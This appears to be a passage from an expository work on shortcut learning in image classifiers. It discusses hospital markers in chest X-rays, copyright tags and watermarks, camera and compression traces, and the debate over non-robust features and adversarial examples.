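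When people assume that an AI ignores whatever a person would ignore, they show what *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) calls "cognitive anthropomorphism", the expectation that a machine's intelligence works like a person's. This idea is close to the "same strategy assumption" about the rats in the maze, but it also covers what people expect of a machine's mistakes. Mueller gives the example of an unfamiliar dog. A person would just call it a dog, but a classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes has to choose a breed because it has no general class for dogs. An answer such as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" then suggests expertise that the classifier doesn't have.

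Mueller's article is a commentary, not an experiment, but later studies of language models support the idea. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged how difficult tasks were for a language model by human standards, which did not apply to it.

### Two errors of trust

One error is relying on a model because its answers are right. The ten students who at first trusted the wolf classifier made this error, and so would somebody who chose the newsgroup classifier with 94 percent accuracy over the one with 88.6 percent. Explanations can correct this error if they show the cue and the viewer understands why it is a problem.

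People can also make the opposite error and dismiss a model because one cue looks odd. Mueller warns that people may reject useful technology when it doesn't classify as they expect. Heatmaps can make this more likely because they sometimes highlight a tag that the model ignores. Even a correct heatmap can't show whether a highlighted cue, such as the dumbbell's arm, determines the answer or only adds to the score.

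It is less clear how often people make the second error. Earlier research on "algorithm aversion" found that people abandon an algorithm after even minor mistakes and judge it more harshly than a human adviser. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mistakes that look strange to people put them off more than other mistakes do. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. It failed either on the simplest diagrams, which a person would find easy, or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

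Participants responded mainly to how often the tool failed. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, though failures on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI slightly more. The tool drew diagrams rather than classifying photographs, and its pattern of failures was easy to learn, so the result may not apply to an image classifier that relies on an odd cue.

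## Hospital markers, watermarks and camera traces

Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tags to their X-rays themselves, but real X-rays carry similar marks. Technicians often place a metal token in a corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of the token varies between hospitals. Tokens, watermarks and camera traces come from how an image was made, so a person would not treat them as evidence about the lungs or the object it shows.

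### Which hospital took the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a model that detects pneumonia at one hospital also works at others. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent of those from NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. Part of the difference is real, because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to move. Part of it may come from the labels, because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

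With such different rates, the hospital alone predicts the label well. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Its AUC is again the share of correctly ranked pairs, with ties counting as half. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ is the share of the others that come from NIH, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\bigr] = \frac{a+b}{2}$$

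In the two collections combined, $a$ is 0.915 and $b$ is 0.799, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on their test X-rays.

A network can follow this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do so correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens strongly influenced its predictions, but it could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray indicated NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. The regions are not fully independent evidence, because the values for each also depend on neighbouring parts of the picture. Still, covering the token would probably not hide the hospital, because scanners, processing and image compression leave differences across the whole picture.

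The table shows how well a pneumonia detector trained on both hospitals did on different test X-rays.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at the outside hospitals in Indiana. But the detector did no better than 0.815 within either of its own hospitals, where it couldn't use the hospital to tell X-rays apart. The 0.931 was therefore misleadingly high, because it included many pairs of X-rays that the detector could rank by hospital. The 0.815 is imprecise, since only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

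Detectors trained at a single hospital give clearer evidence of a real loss in performance. The NIH detector's AUC fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai detector's AUC fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Neither detector did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained.

To test whether the unequal rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

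| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the disease rates were equal, the two scores were nearly the same. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the detector did at the hospitals it had trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana scores are based on 39 cases, so the differences within that column could be due to chance, but the gap between the two columns was statistically significant for all four sets with unequal rates.

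A detector trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent against 32.8). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

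A cue can also predict a diagnosis at every hospital without helping doctors diagnose new patients. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse itself. It would then recognise patients who are already receiving treatment and miss those who still need a diagnosis. Photographs of skin lesions carry the same risk if doctors mostly place a ruler or draw ink marks beside lesions they already find suspicious.

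### COVID-19 detectors and side markers

Early in the pandemic, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could predict the label from any systematic difference between the collections. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained networks this way on 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

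The researchers expected fewer shortcuts when they trained on the Spanish X-rays instead, because the positive and negative pictures came from the same region and the same research team had published them. But these networks also did well on their own collection and poorly on the other one. The negative pictures came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two groups dated from different periods. The gap in performance remained with simpler networks, and also when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

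Heatmaps often highlighted the side markers, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the network's probability of COVID-19. On the negative X-ray, the new marker raised the log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. On the positive X-ray, the log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds on the positive X-ray as much as the marker did, and only four raised them more on the negative one. Because the test used a single pair of X-rays, it shows that a marker can outweigh everything else in the picture but not how often this happens.

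The X-rays also contained real signs of disease. An image generator that learned to make negative X-rays look positive changed the brightness of the lungs as a radiologist would expect, though it also added and removed markers. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance comes from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared at new hospitals, which supports most of this conclusion. For the rest, they argue that some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, also work at new hospitals, but they did not measure how much these contributed. If they are right, even a good result at an outside hospital doesn't prove that a detector uses the lungs.

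In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues also found high accuracy on X-rays from familiar sources and poor accuracy on those from new ones. They call a feature "confounding" if a person would clearly rule it out, which is close to what "human-incongruent" means.

Careful collection can remove at least some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests datasets instead of finished detectors, using networks that respond only to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays, a detector could use that property as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each predicted the label in COVIDx, a dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

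*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, still names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable X-ray models. However, its claim that such models are lacking relies on a review done one year into the pandemic, so it is weak evidence about current medical models.

### The horse and the photographer's tag

A mark as small as a copyright notice can have the same effect in ordinary photographs. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. A Fisher vector classifier is an older type that describes small patches of a picture with fixed measurements, summarises how they differ from typical patches, and computes a class score from the summary. The deep network was far better on birds, with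 an average precision of 80.8 percent against 45.9. On horses the two were almost equal, at 81.6 and 80.5 percent, so the older classifier seemed to have learned to recognise horses well.

To find out what each classifier used, the researchers computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the class score and divides it backwards through the layers until every pixel has a share:

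$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to unit $j$. If a unit has a share of 4 and received contributions of 6 and 2, it passes back 3 and 1. In this basic version, the shares within each layer add up to the class score.

For a photograph of a horse, the deep network's heatmap marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the bottom left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues.

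The older classifier failed both the removal test and the cue-only test. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These are selected pictures, but an average over many heatmaps also showed a strong focus on the corner.

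Deep networks can use an object's context, as Xiao and colleagues showed in tests with backgrounds borrowed from other images. Bach and colleagues' earlier conclusion, that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context, was therefore too general. The deep network in their comparison had also learned an odd cue, which they missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes.

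### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues found that cue with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which looks for patterns across many heatmaps at once:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group the heatmaps that resemble each other.
4. Show a person the groups that stand clearly apart.

The third step uses spectral clustering. Let $W_{ij}$ be the similarity of heatmaps $i$ and $j$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of $W$. If the heatmaps fall into several groups with no similarity between groups, the matrix $L = D - W$ has exactly one zero eigenvalue per group. Real groups overlap a little, so some of these eigenvalues are only close to zero. Counting the eigenvalues before the jump to larger values gives an estimate of the number of groups.

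For the Fisher vector classifier, the method found four groups of horse pictures. The heatmaps marked the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other parts of the riding setting in another. In the remaining two groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, they marked the tag. The classifier therefore had other ways to recognise horses in pictures without a tag.

The deep network's heatmaps for "aeroplane" fell into unusually distinct groups. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

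In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the horse analysis with new software. The bird heatmaps formed one fairly uniform cloud, while the horse heatmaps had several small clusters off to the side. All the pictures in these clusters had copyright notices, and the notice differed slightly from cluster to cluster.

They also tested the method by adding a grey square of two by two pixels to the corner of half of one class's training pictures. Every network trained this way did worse than a normal network when the square appeared on the wrong class, so all of them had learned to use the square as a cue. But the heatmaps separated into clearer groups in only some of the settings, so a class without separate groups may still have a spurious feature. The method probably works best for cues that stay in one place, such as a tag in a corner, because they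 make heatmaps look alike.

### Cardboard boxes with Chinese watermarks

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how the same kind of analysis found a watermark cue in ImageNet. VGG16, a widely used network, recognised the class "carton" partly by Chinese watermarks across the training pictures. The watermarks name carton factories or people to contact there.

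Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested how many other networks use this cue. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48 percent of them, compared with 76 percent of all pictures. The researchers built ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, over the centre of every validation picture. The table shows some of their results, with changes in percentage points.

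| Network | Accuracy without watermark | Accuracy with watermark | Change in average "carton" probability | Change in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 49.4% | +7.56 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 67.2% | +1.20 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | 73.4% | +0.82 | +34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million captioned pictures | 76.5% | 72.1% | +0.01 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 2 billion captioned pictures | 77.9% | 74.3% | +0.03 | +16 |
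| Average of all networks tested | 78.6% | 67.9% | +1.74 | +26.7 |

Accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average, but by less for larger networks and those trained on more data. Confusion with cartons can explain only part of this drop. For the ResNet-50, accuracy fell by 26.7 points while the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.56. For the first CLIP model, that probability hardly changed. The characters may make the object harder to recognise, and the watermark may also count as evidence for other classes. *Mark My Words* (2023) supports the second explanation, because it found that Chinese watermarks affect many other ImageNet classes in every network it studied.

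The last column is better evidence of a link with cartons. Every network recognised more cartons when the pictures had a watermark across them, which should have made the cartons harder to recognise. Even CLIP gained 12 points or more, although 12 points is only six pictures because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. CLIP's training data are a likely reason for the gain, since Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures used to train some CLIP models. They also found that training a network to avoid one shortcut can strengthen another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) connects this effect with corrections that cover only some of the shortcuts.

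### Traces of the camera

People can see a watermark once they look for it, but other properties of a photograph, such as the camera model, the exposure or the amount of JPEG compression, are often invisible. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied these properties in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They tested 47 vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

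For each property, the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the property from the list. Encoders trained on captioned pictures, such as CLIP, contained the most information about these properties. With some of them, the classifier picked the correct compression level out of six more than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for guessing.

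Cameras are harder to test because people use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier could guess the camera from the subject. The researchers therefore covered the central 95 percent of each picture, which left too little to recognise the object. They also took the training and test pictures from different photographers. With every caption-trained encoder, the classifier still picked the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20 percent of the time, and with some more than 30 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The encoders therefore capture some information about the camera, but identifying it from the edge of a picture is far from reliable.

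A trace in the list of numbers is harmful only if it affects recognition. To test whether it does, Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of the training pictures with the most similar lists. They then changed the compression of the training pictures. For example, if the test picture was a heavily compressed dog, the misleading arrangement had lightly compressed training pictures of dogs and heavily compressed ones of everything else. The helpful arrangement was the reverse.

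For some encoders, accuracy differed greatly between the two arrangements. Accuracy was only slightly lower with random compression than with the same compression for all pictures. The compression trace therefore distorts recognition mainly when it is associated with the class, and it can raise accuracy as well as lower it. The two extreme arrangements are artificial, but a weaker association between compression and class could arise if most pictures of a class came from one source.

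The researchers found a similar effect with real cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject among other pictures. Every encoder did worse when those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. In the worst cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to below 85 percent. People may be able to see some of the differences between pictures from a modern phone and a camera from 2014 or earlier, but they would still match two pictures of the same scene.

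*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that networks are sensitive to these traces because, in the training data, the traces are associated with what the pictures show. The paper measures the association between compression and class with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The value was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k. Both values are small, but networks trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the traces. In Neuhaus and colleagues' tests, training on ImageNet-21k had reduced reliance on flags and bird feeders, so the same data can make networks rely less on one kind of cue and more on another.

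The two datasets differ in many other ways, so the researchers also controlled the association directly. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings, then recompressed a chosen share of its pictures with that setting and the rest with random settings. As the share rose, networks trained on the pictures became more sensitive to compression. Strong associations also lowered accuracy on the original test pictures. But accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed in the same way as the training set, so an ordinary test would have shown an improvement.

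Information about compression was easy to read from the early layers of all these networks. It weakened in the deeper layers of a network trained on the original ImageNet, but kept growing when the training pictures had a strong association between compression and class. Resizing and camera manufacturer also became easier to read from networks trained on recompressed pictures, although the researchers had changed only the compression. These networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel patterns in general.

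Captions can create the same association. In about 40 million captioned pictures with camera data, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, as one would expect when photographers stand at the edge of the pitch. They trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million of these pictures, in which the association between camera settings and topic was weak, natural or strong. The type of camera interfered more with the encoders trained on the strong association.

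Images made without a camera can also contain such traces. Networks trained only on images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on photographs, although every image had the same high-quality compression. The generator probably reproduced traces from the photographs in its own training data.

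## Patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label

Compression traces have a known cause, and software can measure them. Networks also respond to invisible patterns that nobody knows how to describe. Researchers found these patterns through adversarial examples, which are pictures altered on purpose to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) retells a famous case in which a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence after a change that people can't detect.

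Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial changes to images work because they alter patterns that predict the label in new photographs as well as in the training set. A common explanation had been that networks had picked up random quirks of their training pictures.

### Useful but easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues call any function that turns a picture into a number a feature. Suppose there are two classes, so that the label $y$ is either 1 or −1, and scale the feature $f$ to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

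$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\,f(x)\bigr] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ of permitted small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but fails the second condition. In a made-up example of telling dogs from cats, the shape of the muzzle might score 0.6 on the first measure. If small changes can lower this by at most 0.1, the feature still scores at least 0.5 and is robust. A faint pattern of pixels might score 0.4, but small changes might lower that by 0.7, to −0.3, and the pattern would then point to the wrong animal.

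Ordinary training uses unaltered pictures, so it rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. The researchers write that, to a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other feature that predicts the label equally well.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that this definition is too loose. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all real pictures, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. Evidence that networks learn anything of interest from them must therefore come from the experiment, not the definition.

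### A training set full of wrong labels

The researchers started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose a new class, altered the picture imperceptibly so that the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A person would see, for example, a normal photograph of a dog labeled "frog". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

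They chose the new class in two ways. In one version they picked it at random, so a picture's visible content did not predict its label (about one label in ten was right by chance). In the other they used the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and no label was right. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones.

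| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, every class shifted | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11.1% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because CIFAR-10's classes are equally common. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes are dogs, so a network that always answered "dog" could be right more than half the time. But the relabelled training sets don't favor that answer, since at most about a tenth of their pictures are labelled "dog".

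The shifted version is more striking because the visible features also predicted the training labels, but those labels named the wrong class. A network that learned these features would call dogs "frog" in the test. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network's test answers matched the true labels 43.7 percent of the time and the shifted labels only 16.2 percent, so it relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible animals.

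A control supports this reading. The researchers made another shifted set with a network they trained to resist small changes, which therefore used few non-robust features. A new network trained on that set had no strong invisible patterns to learn from, so it learned what a person would have learned, and gave the shifted label 65.5 percent of the time and the true label only 5.8 percent.

They also tried the reverse, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was 85.4 percent accurate on normal photographs, about ten points less than usual. But it still classified 48.2 percent correctly after small adversarial changes, compared with 4.5 percent for a network trained on the original pictures. The lost accuracy fits the idea that the missing patterns were useful, although the rebuilding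 may have removed other information too.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that non-robust features are real regularities of the data, and that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon". The features seem strange only by a human standard of which pictures are similar. If a network relies on them, an explanation of its answers in terms people understand must leave out part of what the network used.

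### Did the answers leak from the first network?

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the invited researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling result, although both had been sceptical. The dispute was about how to interpret the result.

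*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the alterations aren't necessary. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1 percent accuracy, had it label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels correctly classified 49.7 percent of the test photographs. In another variant, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digits to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing and these labels then recognised 91 percent of handwritten digits.

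Wallace argues that the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them, so a new network trained on those labels partly copies the old one. Researchers call this distillation. The relabelling experiment would then be another case of distillation, because its labels also came from a trained network.

The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They argue that the new network can't have copied the old one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two have different designs. It can only have copied features, and these help with new photographs only if they predict the label there. They suggest that Wallace's half-trained network may have associated green backgrounds with frogs and so labelled a horse on grass "frog". A new network would learn the same association from this wrong label, and that association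 would help it classify photographs of real frogs.

In his simplest example, Wallace gave 32 random points random labels, had a small network memorise them, and trained a second network on altered points with the opposite labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 points, where guessing would give 16. Because random labels follow no rule, the second network could only have learned what the first had memorised. But Wallace tested it on the same points that the first had memorised. On new points with random labels, neither network could do better than guessing. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on new photographs, so this kind of memorisation can't account for their result.

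The leak could still have consisted of visible features. Altering a picture to push it towards "cat" may make it very slightly more cat-like, in ways that a person could recognise if the changes were larger. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this by training a simple classifier on only ten robust features. The classifier was 23.5 percent accurate when trained on the randomly relabelled pictures, so visible features explain at least part of the 63.3 percent accuracy. When trained on the shifted set, it was only 6.8 percent accurate, which is below chance. The shifted set is therefore the better evidence, because visible features don't explain its 43.7 percent accuracy.

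Nakkiran found that some alterations contain nothing useful to learn. These fooled the network they were made for almost every time, but fooled a freshly trained network in only 1.7 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the usual kind. After training on a shifted set of such pictures, a network gave the true label 2.8 percent of the time and the shifted label 70.8 percent of the time. So some adversarial examples don't depend on real regularities. The original team agrees and says it never claimed otherwise. The result also supports the team's case against Wallace, because these labels came from a trained network too, yet no useful features leaked.

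Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the claim further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture, while robust features are useful for training with or without labels. A pattern can therefore predict labels reliably and still contain little other information about what a picture shows.

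Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. They start from the idea that a network stores each feature as a direction in its list of activations. If it stores more features than the list has entries, a condition called superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles. A feature $i$ with strength $a_i$ then also adds a small false amount to feature $j$:

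$$a_i\,\langle f_i, f_j\rangle$$

In ordinary pictures, features interfere with each other only slightly. But if ten features with a strength of 1 each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, together they activate "cat" at a strength of 1. On this account, an alteration that seems meaningless is a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, and training on such mixtures teaches a network something about those features.

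In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a network easier to fool with adversarial examples, and that training a network to resist them reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure of superposition. They write that there is still no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples.

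### The same effect with plausible changes

In the relabelling experiment, the changes only had to be small. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) also required each altered picture to be a plausible member of its new class. They used WaterBirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A network trained on the altered pictures with their new labels was 86.5 percent accurate on normal test pictures, compared with 87.6 percent for one trained in the ordinary way.

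It also depended less on the background. Its accuracy on its worst type of picture was 76.1 percent. The ordinary network reached 65.0 percent on its own worst type, and networks trained on alterations that did not have to be plausible reached 57 to 63 percent on theirs. Apparently, a plausible change towards "landbird" has to alter the bird, so the new label gives information about the bird.

Three details weaken the comparison with the 2019 experiment. The changes are supposed to be meaningful to people, but the researchers had to magnify them 40 times to make them visible in print. The networks had already learned from other pictures before this training. And the paper defines the new label as different from the true one but also describes it as random. Both can't be true with only two classes, because a random label would be correct about half the time.

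### Do people respond to the same patterns?

If non-robust features are real, human vision might register them too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 by showing people altered photographs for around 70 milliseconds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, describe the effect as small but statistically significant. When a picture of a cat had been altered to make networks classify it as a dog, participants were slightly more likely to answer "dog". Their accuracy fell by less than 10 percent, while networks misclassified the same pictures with high confidence.

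Zhou and Firestone reported a much stronger similarity between people and networks in 2019, mostly with a different kind of image, one that resembles no familiar object but that a network confidently assigns to a class. About 90 percent of participants picked the network's label from a list at rates above chance.

Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the 90 percent counts participants, not answers. In the hardest version, each person chose among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures. Anyone who matched the network on two or more pictures counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. If $K$ is the number of matches that a blindfolded person would get by guessing, this method gives

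$$P(K\ge 2)+\tfrac12 P(K=1)\approx 0.26+0.19=0.45$$

Forty-five percent of blindfolded participants would have "agreed" with the network. In the actual data, people chose the network's label for about 10 percent of the pictures, compared with 2 percent expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants matched the network on half the pictures or more. The above-chance agreement came mainly from a few images that resemble their labels, such as one labeled "chain-link fence."

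Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own.

| Pictures and choices | Agreement with the network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers picked at random | 49.8% | 25% |
| Wrong answers that share a colour or shape with the picture | 28.5% | 25% |
| Most recognisable picture for each label | well above chance | 25% |
| Least recognisable picture for each label | below chance | 25% |
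| Pictures made to fool ImageNet networks | 26% | 10% |
| Pictures made to fool networks that read digits | near chance | 10% |
| Pictures that look like television static | at chance | 33% |
| Pictures that fool at least nine of ten networks, similar wrong answers | below chance | 25% |

The first two rows explain much of the disagreement between the studies. For one picture of a bright orange curve, a network chose "volcano" from 1,000 options with more than 99 percent confidence. People can rule out most random alternatives from the colour alone, but they can't tell whether the curve belongs to a volcano, a lighter or a table lamp. The researchers picked the similar alternatives by their own judgement, which made agreement harder, so the 28.5 percent isn't a neutral measure either.

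Nonsense pictures also differ from the photographs in the relabelling experiment, so neither side's figures show directly how people respond to non-robust features. The results with flashed photographs are more relevant, and suggest that people are somewhat sensitive to such features, but not enough to matter when they have time to look.

### Signal, noise or artefact

The relabelling result suggests that the patterns aren't noise, but Buckner argues that they may be artefacts rather than properties of the objects. Artefacts are systematic patterns produced when an instrument interacts with the world. For example, a viewer can work out where a light source is from a lens flare, even though there was no ring of light in front of the camera. Similarly, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn drop in pitch as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know about the effect might conclude that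 the horn itself has changed, but one who does can work out the train's speed from the shift.

Buckner's mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. One can approximate a signal that jumps between −1 and 1 by adding up smooth waves:

$$S_N(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\bigl((2k-1)x\bigr)}{2k-1}$$

The sum overshoots just beside each jump. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump, but its height settles at about 1.18 instead of 1. The overshoot reliably shows where the signal jumps but gives the wrong height. Whether to use it therefore depends on what one wants to know and whether one knows where it comes from.

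Buckner suggests that non-robust features could arise in a similar way as a picture passes through a network's layers, and proposes checking whether the same feature appears with many different methods. The evidence so far is mixed. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of five different designs could learn from the same relabelled pictures, which is evidence that the features are not a quirk of one design. But these networks all learned from labels, and the features lost most of their usefulness when Li, Wang and colleagues trained networks without labels. If superposition is the cause, the features would also be partly a product of how networks store information.

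A pattern that people can't see can still be real rather than an artefact. For example, many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people.

### Emeralds, and the arm again

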